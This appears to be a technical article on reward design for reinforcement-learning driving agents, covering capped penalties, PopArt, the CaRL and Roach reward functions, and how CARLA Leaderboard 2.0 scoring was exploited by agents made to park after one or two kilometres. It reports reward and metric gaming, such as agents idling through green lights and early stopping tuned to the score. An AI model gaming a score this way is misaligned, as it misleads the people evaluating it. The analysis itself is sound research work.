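Training on the true reward can lead to a lower score, as it did in the game Time Pilot. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, because both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median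 difference in score, relative to human performance, was +0.4% and the mean was +34%.

Clipping changed what the agents did but wasn't necessary for good results, though it can help a little. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games at once. With PopArt, the agent's median score was 110% of the human level with clipping and 101% without. The same kind of agent without PopArt scored about 60% with clipping and close to 0% without.

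Reward scale still matters in newer experiments. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied all rewards in a simple game called Catch by 1,000. A standard actor-critic method scored about 0.002, and the same method with PopArt rescaling scored about 0.996. At the original scale, both scored above 0.97. Both failed when the rewards were a thousand times smaller than the originals, so rescaling helped only when rewards were too large.

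With PopArt, a driving agent does not need clipping to keep its learning rate stable. The noise described by the lemma remains, because PopArt does not change any probabilities or produce more accidents to learn from.

### A cap on a robot's speed penalty

A robotics experiment offers more direct evidence that a cap can rescue training. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated robots to reach a position and stay there. Two of them were the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright, and the Franka, an arm with seven joints. The reward had the form

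reward = position term − β × (sum of squared joint speeds)

where β sets the weight of the speed penalty. In the capped version, the sum of squared speeds could count for no more than 4, and the position term stayed as it was. The table gives the longest time for which each robot held its target, averaged over test runs, and the critic's mean squared error.

| Robot | Speed penalty | Time at target | Critic error |
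|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | none (β = 0) | 6.87 s | 320 |
| Pendubot | β = 1, no cap | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | β = 1, capped | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Franka | none (β = 0) | 14.58 s | 0.495 |
| Franka | β = 1, no cap | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Franka | β = 1, capped | 9.46 s | 149 |

These figures come from one random seed per condition, but tests with five seeds showed the same collapse without the cap and a substantial recovery with it.

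A few extremely low returns caused the collapse. In the uncapped Pendubot runs, the returns that the critic had to predict averaged −928, but the lowest was about −3 million. Under squared error, an error 1,000 times as large adds a million times as much to the loss, so those few samples dominated the critic's training. With the cap, the lowest return was about −1,150.

Both robots did best with no speed penalty. The position term already rewards staying at the target, which a robot can only do by slowing down, so the speed penalty added only noise. Comfort terms in driving may sometimes be similarly redundant, but a collision penalty usually is not, because progress rewards alone do not distinguish a scrape from a fatal crash.

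Another of Zhang and colleagues' tests is closer to that situation. They specified only the position and orientation of the Franka's hand, so the arm could keep moving while the hand stayed in place. This time a speed penalty was necessary, but a small weight was enough. Without the penalty, the joints were slow enough only 9% of the time. A weight of 0.001 raised this to 78%, and the arm held its target for about 15 seconds.

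The level of the cap also matters. The Pendubot succeeds only when each joint turns at less than 0.5 radians per second, which puts the sum of squared speeds below 0.5, far under the cap of 4. The penalty therefore still varies with speed in the range that decides success, and the cap removes only differences between very fast movements. A cap on collision penalties removes the differences that matter most if it gives all severe crashes the same penalty and preserves only the differences between minor scrapes.

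### The car that learns not to drive

Even without noise, a large penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. In the earlier example, a completed trip earned 10 points and staying parked earned nothing, so a crash penalty of 990 made driving worthwhile only at crash rates below 1%. A new agent that crashes on half of its trips has an expected return of 5 − 495 = −490 per trip. It correctly learns that parking is better than driving at its current skill level. Once it parks, it gets no more driving experience and cannot improve.

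In *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) use a small penalty for straying from the path because they say a much larger one tends to make the car wait for the episode to run out. Their CARLA agent loses 1 point for straying more than 2 metres from its path, compared with 200 for a collision. They also subtract 0.1 points at every step to keep the car moving.

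The 200-point collision penalty is small relative to the reward for speed. At every step, the agent earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, so at the target speed of 8 metres per second it recovers the penalty in 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds, before other reward terms. In tests on random roads, the trained agent collided on 14.3% of drives and failed to make enough progress on only 0.3%. An agent trained with an older algorithm, soft actor-critic, under the same reward function collided on 8% of drives but failed to make enough progress on 41%. Whether an agent makes enough progress therefore depends on how well it learns as well as on the size of the penalty.

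In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) asked a language model and a human expert to tune the reward weights for a racing game over several rounds. The goal was to complete laps quickly without leaving the track. After each round of training, the language model or the expert saw summary statistics and proposed new weights. The language model's agent eventually completed 80.4% of its laps. The expert's rounds are more useful for isolating the effect of a penalty, because after the second one the expert changed only the off-road penalty and kept the other weights fixed.

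| Off-road weight | Stay-on-track weight | Success | Off road | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| −1 | 1 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 1 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| −20 | 1 | 86.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| −50 | 1 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| −100 | 1 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% |

The weight on speed was 1 in every round. Up to −50, a larger penalty made the agent safer and more successful, with no sign of excessive caution. At −100, success collapsed and more than half of the drives ran out of time. But the timeout rate was highest with a penalty weight of only −1 and no reward for following the track, so too little guidance can also keep an agent from driving.

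The results at −100 also varied widely between seeds, the random starting points for separate training runs. The mean success rate was 26.0% with a standard deviation of 43.4 percentage points, compared with 93.6% and 12.1 points at −50. Each penalty had five seeds with 50 test drives each, and only one set of lap counts matches each mean and standard deviation. The five agents completed 50, 50, 49, 49 and 36 laps at −50, and 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0 at −100. Afonso and colleagues report a confidence interval of about 21% to 32% for the −100 result, but it pools all 250 drives and so doesn't reflect the variation between seeds.

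Four of the five agents at −100 did worse than the worst agent at −50, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the remaining agent completed every lap, so good driving was still possible at −100. It was also still well rewarded, because a car that never leaves the track never incurs the off-road penalty and gets the same return at either weight. Most of the agents failed to learn to drive this way, which suggests a problem with training that a designer can address without permanently lowering the penalty.

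### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a collision penalty strict enough for real roads would leave the agent stuck in a policy of not moving. They reply that the right penalty during training depends on how well the agent currently drives, but the true reward function describes the task and should not change with the agent's skill. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. Any distortion of the reward is then temporary, and the final reward function has the risk tolerance the designer wants.

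For the trip worth 10 points, driving beats parking as long as the penalty is below 10(1 − p)/p, where p is the current crash rate. This limit is 10 points at a crash rate of 50%, 90 at 10%, 990 at 1% and 9,990 at 0.1%. A designer could keep the penalty just below the limit and raise it as the crash rate falls. If the agent stops improving, the designer has to stop raising the penalty, or the agent will park.

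Knox and colleagues propose this but do not test it. The racing expert also raised the penalty in steps, but each weight had its own round of training. A direct test would be to continue training the −50 agents at −100. Four of them had already learned to stay on the track almost without fail, so they would rarely incur the larger penalty and would have little reason to slow down.

A schedule does not solve the noise problem. As crashes become rarer, each one carries a larger penalty, so the variance grows as the lemma predicts. The last stages need many more drives than the first. A designer who stops early, once the car appears to drive well, leaves the penalty below its true value, which has the same effect as an absolute cap.

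### Rewards that never fall below zero

Some designers limit penalties to stop the agent from crashing on purpose, as a car stuck behind an obstacle might do to avoid further penalties. If no step can bring a negative reward, ending the episode early never raises the return. Designers can ensure this by raising negative rewards to zero or by adding a large enough constant to every step's reward, but the two methods affect a cautious car differently.

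highway-env takes the second approach when it maps its rewards onto the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the weight on speed is 0.4 and the weight on collisions is 1. Before the mapping, a car at the lowest rewarded speed scores 0, a car at full speed scores 0.4, and a crash at the lowest speed scores −1. After the mapping, these become 0.71, 1 and 0. Each step without a crash now earns at least 0.71 points, so a crash that ends the drive forfeits a lot of reward. But a slow car also earns 71% of the maximum, which gives the agent little reason to take risks for speed.

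With a reward floor of zero, a stationary car earns nothing. If the floor also applies to crashes, no drive can have a total reward below zero, so driving is at least as good as parking, even for an untrained agent that crashes every time. The agent keeps driving and learning, but when it crashes, it loses only the reward it could have earned later.

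## What changes when a penalty cannot exceed the reward already earned?

One form of relative cap keeps the episode's total from falling below zero. If a car has earned E points when it crashes and the full penalty is C, it loses min(C, E) points. The risk the agent accepts then depends on how much it has earned and on whether the crash ends the drive.

### The price of a crash along the route

Suppose the ten-kilometre trip continues after a crash and the floor applies throughout. The points still ahead are the same with or without a crash, so they drop out of the comparison. Merging gains g with probability 1 − q and loses min(C, E) with probability q, which gives a break-even risk of

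q* = g / (g + min(C, E))

With g = 0.5 and a full penalty of 1,000, the break-even risk without the cap is 0.05% throughout the trip. With the cap, it is 0.5/4.5, or about 11%, after 4 km, which is more than 200 times as high. At the start, E is zero and the break-even risk is 100%, so any merge that might succeed is worth attempting. The agent accepts less risk as its total reward rises, but it still accepts a 4.8% risk at the destination.

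If the crash also ends the drive, the car loses both the points it has earned and the points still to come, which always total 10. Staying in lane returns 10, a successful merge returns 10.5 and a crash returns 0, so the break-even risk is 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%, wherever the gap appears.

| What a crash does | At the start | After 4 km | At the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the drive, no penalty | 4.8% | 7.7% | 100% |
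| Relative cap, drive continues | 100% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Relative cap, drive ends | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Penalty of 1,000, drive ends | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Unlike termination, a relative cap deters risks late in the trip, when the car has more reward to lose. Combining the two makes the agent equally cautious throughout the trip, but a crash still loses only the reward for the whole trip. For the same merge, the agent would accept a crash risk of up to 33% on a 1 km trip and about 0.5% on a 100 km trip. The whole trip would have to be worth 499.5 points for the break-even risk to fall to 0.1%.

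The cap also distorts severe penalties more than mild ones. After 4 km, it leaves a 2-point penalty for a scrape unchanged but cuts a 1,000-point penalty for a fatal crash to 4, so the crash penalty is twice the scrape penalty instead of 500 times as large.

A penalty deters crashes even less when it is capped at the reward earned in the same step. If the car earns 0.001 points per step, a crash can take away only 0.001 points. If the drive continues after a crash, attempting a merge worth 0.5 points has a positive expected reward at any crash risk below 99.8%.

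These thresholds assume that the agent can tell how much reward it has earned. An agent that sees only the surrounding traffic cannot be reckless at the start and careful at the end. It must choose one level of caution for situations that look alike, based on the average loss from a crash across them.

### No crash rate makes parking better

If no drive can return less than zero, parking, which earns nothing, is never better than driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash reduces the total to zero. If the probability of a crash is p, the expected return from driving is 10(1 − p), so an agent that crashes on 99 trips out of 100 still averages 0.1 points per trip. As long as some drives end with a positive total, there is therefore no indifference point of the kind Knox and colleagues describe, where driving and parking are equally good.

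The agent still prefers a safe way of finishing the trip to a dangerous one, but a problem arises when no safe way exists. In fog so thick that half of all trips would end in a crash, a sensible driver would wait. The agent would set off, because driving has an expected return of 5 and waiting has a return of zero. If the designer gave the agent 2 points for waiting safely, waiting would have a higher expected return than driving at any crash rate above 80%.

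### When there is nothing left to lose

A car whose total has fallen to zero loses nothing for a second violation. If a crash after 6 km reduces its total to zero, it can run a red light immediately afterwards without losing any points. After another kilometre it has 1 point to lose, and its incentive to drive carefully slowly returns.

When the floor applies only at the end of the episode, a large penalty can prevent the agent from learning which actions are better during the rest of the drive. Progress on a ten-kilometre trip cannot offset a 20-point penalty, so the return is zero whether the car then drives on carefully, stops or hits three more vehicles.

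Reward functions that penalize every collision, like PufferDrive's, avoid this problem. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. An agent that reaches its goal after two collisions finishes with −0.5, which is worse than staying put. *CRAFT* (2026) penalizes only the first collision on each simulated trajectory, but makes the penalty larger at higher speeds to reflect the severity of the impact.

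A designer can also limit minor penalties and let major ones take the return below zero. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores 3.2-second stretches of driving. It multiplies progress by factors for things like speed and lane position, none of which falls below 0.1, so poor driving earns less but never loses points. A collision, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, replaces the whole stretch's return with −5, even if the car has earned nothing.

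### CaRL's reward function

The fullest published case for penalties that scale with reward comes from Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*. They trained driving agents in CARLA and nuPlan, giving them the true positions of other road users in place of camera images. At each step the agent receives

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a terminal penalty that is zero unless the episode ends in certain violations.

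The factors reduce the reward for behaviour that a driver should usually avoid but may need in an emergency. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets one factor to 0. Another falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane line, and a third falls to 0 as the car's speed rises to 8 km/h above the limit. A factor of 0.5 applies when a one-second forecast shows a collision, and uncomfortable acceleration or turning can also cut the reward by up to half.

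This part of the reward function limits the penalty in each step to the reward earned in that step. A car that swerves into the oncoming lane to avoid a child therefore loses very little. But once one factor is 0, the others have no effect, so speeding in the oncoming lane brings no extra penalty in that step. A stationary car also has no progress to lose. Jaeger and colleagues note that a designer can deal with this by applying a factor over many steps. In CARLA, their near-collision and comfort factors last for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. A car travelling at 16.4 km/h, the trained agent's average speed in tests, covers about 228 metres in that time. That distance earns 22.8 points on a 1 km training route, and a near-collision halves that reward.

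Collisions and running a red light instead end the episode with T = 1. Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route and standing still for over 90 seconds also end it, but with T = 0. The car keeps the reward it has already earned, but loses the terminal penalty T and any reward it could still have earned. The terminal penalty therefore combines an absolute cap with termination.

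The appendix to *CaRL* confirms that RC is a percentage, so the whole route is worth 100 points, and that T is 1 point on the same scale. An agent that collides halfway along the route loses 50 + 1 = 51 points, and one that collides at 99% loses 1 + 1 = 2. The loss is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a traffic cone at the same place.

Discounting shrinks the larger figure. Jaeger and colleagues trained at ten steps a second with γ = 0.99. At 16.4 km/h on a 1 km route, the car earns about 0.046 points per step, so all its future progress has a discounted value of about 4.6 points. A collision halfway lowers the discounted return from that moment by about 5.6 points, and one at 99% of the route lowers it by about 1.9. The critic receives the remaining distance as an input but the network that chooses the actions does not, so the agent has little means of becoming more reckless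 as it nears the destination.

### A small terminal penalty and a finite total

Jaeger and colleagues use the terminal penalty to rank violations and argue that it must be small enough not to punish an untrained agent for starting to drive. On a 1 km route, an untrained agent that crashes after 10 metres has earned 1 point and loses 1, so it scores the same as a parked car and would gain from every further metre. If the terminal penalty T were 50, the agent would have to drive more than halfway to outscore a parked car.

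A fully trained agent has the same incentives. An agent that crashed halfway along every route would average 49 points, while one that stayed parked would get zero. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road at the halfway point, and the car can either stay there until the episode ends or try to squeeze past. Staying earns nothing more, while trying to squeeze past can earn the remaining 50 points but loses 1 if the car crashes. Trying therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 50/51, or about 98%.

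On an open road, the incentive to take risks is much weaker because an agent cannot earn more than 100 points, however aggressively it overtakes. Without discounting, taking a risk increases the total reward only if driving carefully would leave part of the route undriven or incur one of the penalty factors. This reward cap does much to compensate for the small crash penalty.

Discounting restores some of the incentive by making early progress worth more than late progress. Jaeger and colleagues rely on it to create urgency because their reward function has no speed bonus. Suppose a car can pull out now or wait five seconds for a safe gap. Waiting reduces the discounted value of its future progress from 4.6 points to about 2.8. Pulling out now then has the higher expected return if the risk of an immediate crash is below 32%. With T = 50, the limit would be about 3.3%. A trained agent may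 be more or less cautious than these figures suggest.

*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) also uses this form to train controllers to follow a planned path on asphalt and ice. Its reward function multiplies progress by factors that shrink with each kind of error, and subtracts a fixed 1 point if the episode ends in a collision or off the road.

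### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues' other reason for a finite total came from Roach, an earlier CARLA agent introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021). Roach's reward function adds separate terms together. The speed term is

1 − |v − v_desired| / 6

where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The desired speed is 6 on a clear road and falls to zero as the car nears an obstacle. Other terms subtract 0.5 points per metre from the lane centre, 1 point per radian of heading error and 0.1 for changes in steering. A collision ends the episode and costs 1 + v points.

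At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full point at every step, as much as a car driving perfectly. When the light turns green, standing still earns nothing but carries no risk of a collision, and in CARLA the green phase is often short and the red phase long. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward function sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect points at the next red.

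Suppose a car earns 1 point at every step, which gives it a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. At ten steps a second, waiting through a five-second green light loses 39.5 of those points. Crossing the junction keeps them, but a crash at 6 metres per second brings a 7-point penalty and loses the 100 points to come. If a crash would happen immediately, waiting is better whenever the probability of a crash is above 39.5/107, or 37%, and a car early in training might well crash that often.

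Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with an agent trained for about 2 million simulator steps. In many training runs the behaviour later disappeared, but the trained agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. In one case the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the junction and sped up to 5 after it, presumably because slowing down improved its chance of meeting a red light.

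CaRL's reward function removes the incentive because a stationary car makes no progress and so earns nothing, whatever the colour of the light. It does this by limiting the positive reward, and limiting the penalties would not have helped.

### What happened when the training batches grew

The main experiment in *CaRL* compares the two reward functions under PPO, a common training algorithm. PPO updates the policy from mini-batches, which are groups of samples from the driving experience it collects. Larger mini-batches let designers spread the work over more processors. Jaeger and colleagues trained five agents per condition on 10 million samples each and tested them on 36 CARLA routes with staged hazards. The table gives the mean driving score, out of 100, and the standard deviation between agents.

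| Reward function | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, the Roach reward function gave better results. Its detailed terms specify a target speed and position at every step, while CaRL's mostly reward progress along the route. With large mini-batches, the Roach agents learned not to drive at all on many routes. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation in updates that can help an agent escape a poor strategy.

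The arithmetic suggests why parking was such a strategy. Early in training, a car might be moving at 3 metres per second, 1 metre from the lane centre and 0.25 radians (14 degrees) off course. Under Roach's reward, it earns 0.5 for speed but loses 0.5 for position and 0.25 for heading, a total of −0.25 per step. A car standing still in the middle of its lane on a clear road gets zero. The moving car covers 0.3 metres per step, which earns 0.03 points under CaRL's reward on a 1 km route. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the lane-centre factor reduces this to about 0.013, which is still more than the car would earn by parking.

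This is an argument for relative caps on minor penalties, at least while the agent is learning. The experiment supports it but doesn't isolate the effect of the caps, because the two reward functions differ in several other ways, any of which could have contributed to the result. Roach's reward has a rule-based target speed, no fixed total and a crash penalty that grows with speed. Roach also ends the episode when the car strays 3.5 metres from a precomputed lane, compared with 30 metres from the route in CaRL.

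The experiment is even less informative about the crash penalty, because both reward functions use a small one. At 6 metres per second, Roach's 7-point penalty equals the reward from seven steps of perfect driving. CaRL's 1-point penalty equals the reward from 10 metres of progress on a 1 km route, or about 17 steps, so it is larger relative to ordinary reward at that speed. Jaeger and colleagues report no run that changes only T, so their results cannot show whether a larger crash penalty would have made the agents safer or stopped them from learning.

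### Three hundred million samples

The larger mini-batches made it practical to train on far more experience. With 300 million samples and mini-batches of 16,384, CaRL reached a driving score of 64, averaged over three training runs. Training took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. A version trained on 10 million samples with mini-batches of 1,024 scored 31. This is lower than the 38 in the table mainly because Jaeger and colleagues had by then given the agent a wider but coarser view of the road, which takes more experience to use well.

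They also ran Roach with its original training settings, and it scored 22. That agent had trained on 10 million samples, so the 42-point gap does not measure the effect of the reward function. When agents had equal training experience, the best results for the two reward functions were 38 and 34, a difference smaller than the variation between the Roach agents.

Driving scores are also a less direct measure of safety than collision rates, because CARLA's official score limits how much a crash can lower it. On the benchmark's measure, CaRL's collision rate was 0.36 for vehicles and 0.01 for pedestrians, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. PDM-Lite, a planner that follows hand-written rules, did better still, with 0.18 for vehicles and no pedestrian collisions. It completed every route and had a driving score of 73.

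CaRL hit vehicles twice as often as the rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, but the small crash penalty is only one possible reason. PDM-Lite knows in advance which type of staged hazard is coming, and CaRL does not. Many of CaRL's collisions happened when another car ran a red light and struck it from behind, which the benchmark counts as the agent's fault. CaRL also drove 31% faster on average, and Jaeger and colleagues think that PDM-Lite's lower speed may help it avoid collisions. A small crash penalty would encourage faster driving, but the agent would have to be retrained with a larger penalty to find out whether that was the cause.

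The results show that a small crash penalty does not always produce a reckless driver. An agent that lost only one point for a collision, on a 100-point scale, learned to avoid pedestrians almost completely. A collision also forfeited the reward for the rest of the route, and that loss was large enough to make most collisions not worthwhile.

### When the route ends before the episode

Once the car has finished its route, it has no future reward to lose in a collision. This hardly matters in CARLA, because the episode ends when the car finishes the route. In nuPlan, every scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car can finish its route before then. If it collides in the remaining time, it receives only the terminal penalty.

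When Jaeger and colleagues first trained agents in nuPlan, the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. The researchers fixed this with a survival bonus. The revised reward for each step is

r* = (1 − s)r + 100s/N

where N is the number of steps in the scene, here 150, and s is the share of the total that comes from surviving. They set s to 0.6. Progress is then worth up to 40 points, and each step without a terminating violation earns 0.4, which adds up to 60 over the scene.

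Suppose the car finishes its route early and hits something ten seconds into the scene. Under the original reward function, it loses 1 point. With the bonus, it loses 0.4 for the collision and 0.4 for each of the 50 remaining steps, or 20.4 in all. The fix reduces the already small explicit crash penalty, but a crash now also forfeits the reward the car would have earned in the remaining steps.

This episode is the clearest sign in *CaRL* that a limited penalty can encourage risky driving. Jaeger and colleagues describe the behaviour but do not give collision rates from before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. With the bonus, the agent scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions when other traffic replayed recordings, compared with 98.1 for a leading rule-based planner.

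The researchers also tested a version tuned to nuPlan's own score, in which keeping a safe distance, driving comfortably and obeying the speed limit each added points instead of multiplying the reward for progress. The overall score rose by about 2.5 points, though the researchers had also doubled the training data. The collision score barely changed, from 97.36 to 97.23 with recorded traffic and from 97.05 to 97.09 with traffic that reacted to the car. In preliminary tests in CARLA, adding points this way made driving worse because a parked car scores perfectly on distance, comfort and speed. nuPlan largely avoids this problem because each scene starts with the car already moving at the speed of the human driver in the recording.

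### Two rewards for the same starting model

A more controlled comparison comes from Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*. They started with one trained model, which plans the next four seconds of driving from a camera image and the car's recent motion, and continued its training under two different rewards. One was the official score of the NAVSIM benchmark, which *PlanWAM* (2026) gives as

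score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. A trajectory with NC = 0 scores zero regardless of its progress, so a collision removes the whole score but cannot make it negative. The same rule gave a constant threshold of 4.8% on the ten-kilometre trip. A trajectory with perfect TTC and comfort and a progress value of 0.8 scores 0.917. Raising progress to 0.9 increases the score to 0.958, which is enough to offset a collision risk of up to 4.3%.

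The alternative reward scores safe trajectories at least 1 point higher than unsafe ones. Unsafe trajectories score between 0 and 1, depending on how large the violation is and how late it occurs, while safe trajectories score between 2 and 2.75, including at most 0.25 for progress. The table gives the results as percentages, where higher is better.

| Further training | Collisions avoided | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
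|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 |
| Official score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 |

Both rewards raised progress by the same amount and kept the car on the road more often. Under the official score, the model also drove closer to other road users and had more at-fault collisions, roughly 18 per thousand scenes, up from 13. Sun and colleagues give one result per reward, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

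They attribute the improvement to a reward that distinguishes between degrees of danger, whereas the official score treats all collisions alike. The smaller reward for progress probably contributes too, since the same gain in progress is worth only 0.025 points under the layered reward. If the safe trajectory has the best possible safety margins and a collision would still score 0.5, the break-even risk is about 1.1%. If every collision scored zero, it would be 0.9%, so grading the collisions makes the model slightly more tolerant of risk. Grading helps the model learn when every trajectory it tries in a scene ends in a collision, because the official score gives all of them zero, while the graded reward still favours the one that came closest to avoiding a collision.

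## What happened when a driving competition's score limited penalties?

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which research teams submit finished self-driving agents, and the organisers test them on secret routes through a simulated town. Version 2.0 ranked agents by a driving score that multiplied the distance covered by a factor for each infraction, so penalties could not exceed the points a car had earned. At least two leading teams raised their scores by making their cars park after a kilometre or two and abandon the rest of the route. The organisers changed the formula in March 2025.

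The agents' designers, not a learning algorithm, worked out that stopping would improve the score, and they added it as a rule. Both teams trained their agents mainly to imitate the recorded decisions of a rule-based driver, and the driving score played no part in that training. The competition therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning would discover the same loophole, but an agent trained to maximise this score would have the same incentive to stop.

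### How version 2.0 scored a drive

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define the score for one route as

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. An agent's final result is its average score over all routes. Version 2.1 also multiplies R by P, but calculates P from a set of coefficients, which the table lists alongside the old factors.

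| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Taking over four minutes to clear a staged hazard | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Under version 2.0, a car that completes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Each factor applies to the whole route, so a vehicle collision removes 40% of the points the car has already earned and 40% of any it earns later. CaRL's training reward also multiplies progress by penalty factors, but these don't reduce the reward for progress made before the infraction.

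Suppose a route is 10 km long, each kilometre is worth 10 points, and the car is certain to hit a vehicle in the next kilometre. After 1 km it has 10 points, and driving on gives it 20 × 0.6 = 12 after the collision penalty, so it scores higher by continuing. After 2 km it has 20 points, and driving on gives it 30 × 0.6 = 18, so it scores higher by parking. If the car reaches the last kilometre without an infraction, it has 90 points and can finish with 100, or with 60 if it hits a vehicle. Parking is then better only if the risk of a collision exceeds 10/40, or 25%. A careful driver can therefore gain by continuing despite a substantial risk, while a car that crashes often may score higher by stopping.

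Subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each crash would not have this effect. At a constant crash rate, every kilometre would have the same expected value, so the best choice would be to drive the whole route if that value were positive and none of it if it were negative.

### The best distance to drive

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out where a car should stop. Let I be the factor by which infractions shrink the score in an average kilometre. For example, a car that hits 0.5 vehicles and runs 0.2 red lights per kilometre has I = 0.6^0.5 × 0.7^0.2, or about 0.72. On a route of L kilometres, a car that completes a fraction x has driven xL kilometres, so its expected score is roughly

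S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The first part grows steadily with distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. The slope of the curve is

S′(x) = 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I)

which is zero at

x* = −1 / (L · ln I)

Since I is below 1, its logarithm is negative and x* is positive. Multiplying x* by L gives the best distance in kilometres, −1/ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. At that distance, P equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so the car scores highest if it stops when infractions have taken about 63% of its points.

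Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their own agent. With L = 10.295, x* is 0.115, so the car should stop after 1.18 km. The formula gives a score of 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving the whole route.

Stopping early raises the score whenever x* is below 1, which for this route length means whenever I is below 0.907. If every infraction is a vehicle collision, an agent must have fewer than about 0.19 collisions per kilometre, or two per route, before finishing the route becomes its best strategy.

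The formula uses the average number of infractions instead of a random number, so it underestimates the average score of long drives. Some drives have few infractions by chance, and their high scores raise the mean. If all the infractions are vehicle collisions that occur independently at a constant rate, the best distance for this agent rises from 1.18 km to about 1.5 km. Zimmerlin and colleagues also used 1.5 km in the competition, but they did so because they knew that I and L were only estimates.

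### Parking on purpose

Their agent was a version of TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera images and laser scans. They tested it on 20 public routes in CARLA's Town 13 map, which average 12.39 km and contain around 100 staged hazards each. The table compares full drives with drives that stopped after about 1 km, with results averaged over three evaluations. The penalty factor is the average of P, and the last column gives an alternative score they proposed.

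| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| Town 13 withheld | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| Town 13 withheld | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |

Stopping early raised TransFuser++'s driving score from 0.96 to 5.10 without any change in how it drove. In the same results, another agent, UniAD, completed only 1.4% of its routes and scored 0.23. Without stopping early, TransFuser++ drove 48 times as far as UniAD but scored only about four times as much.

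The competition's other rules did little to penalize parking. An agent that takes no action for 180 simulated seconds triggers a shutdown, which ends the route but carries no penalty factor. The penalty for driving too slowly applies only when the car completes a quarter of its route, about 2.6 km on a route of average length, so a car that parks at 1.5 km avoids it.

Zimmerlin and colleagues came first in the 2024 competition's map track, where agents may use a detailed map, and second in its sensors track. CarLLaVA, a camera-only agent built on a vision-language model, won the sensors track. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024) also say openly in *CarLLaVA* that they made the agent stop early to suit the metric. After travelling a set distance, it waited until its steering was nearly straight and then stopped, so that it would not block a junction where other cars might hit it.

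They tried four thresholds on the official test server:

| Stopping threshold | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

The winning entry used a distance threshold of 2.1 km. It completed 18.1% of its routes with an average penalty factor of 0.42, which implies that *I* ≈ 0.63. For that value, the formula gives a best distance of about 2.1 km, which matches the threshold used.

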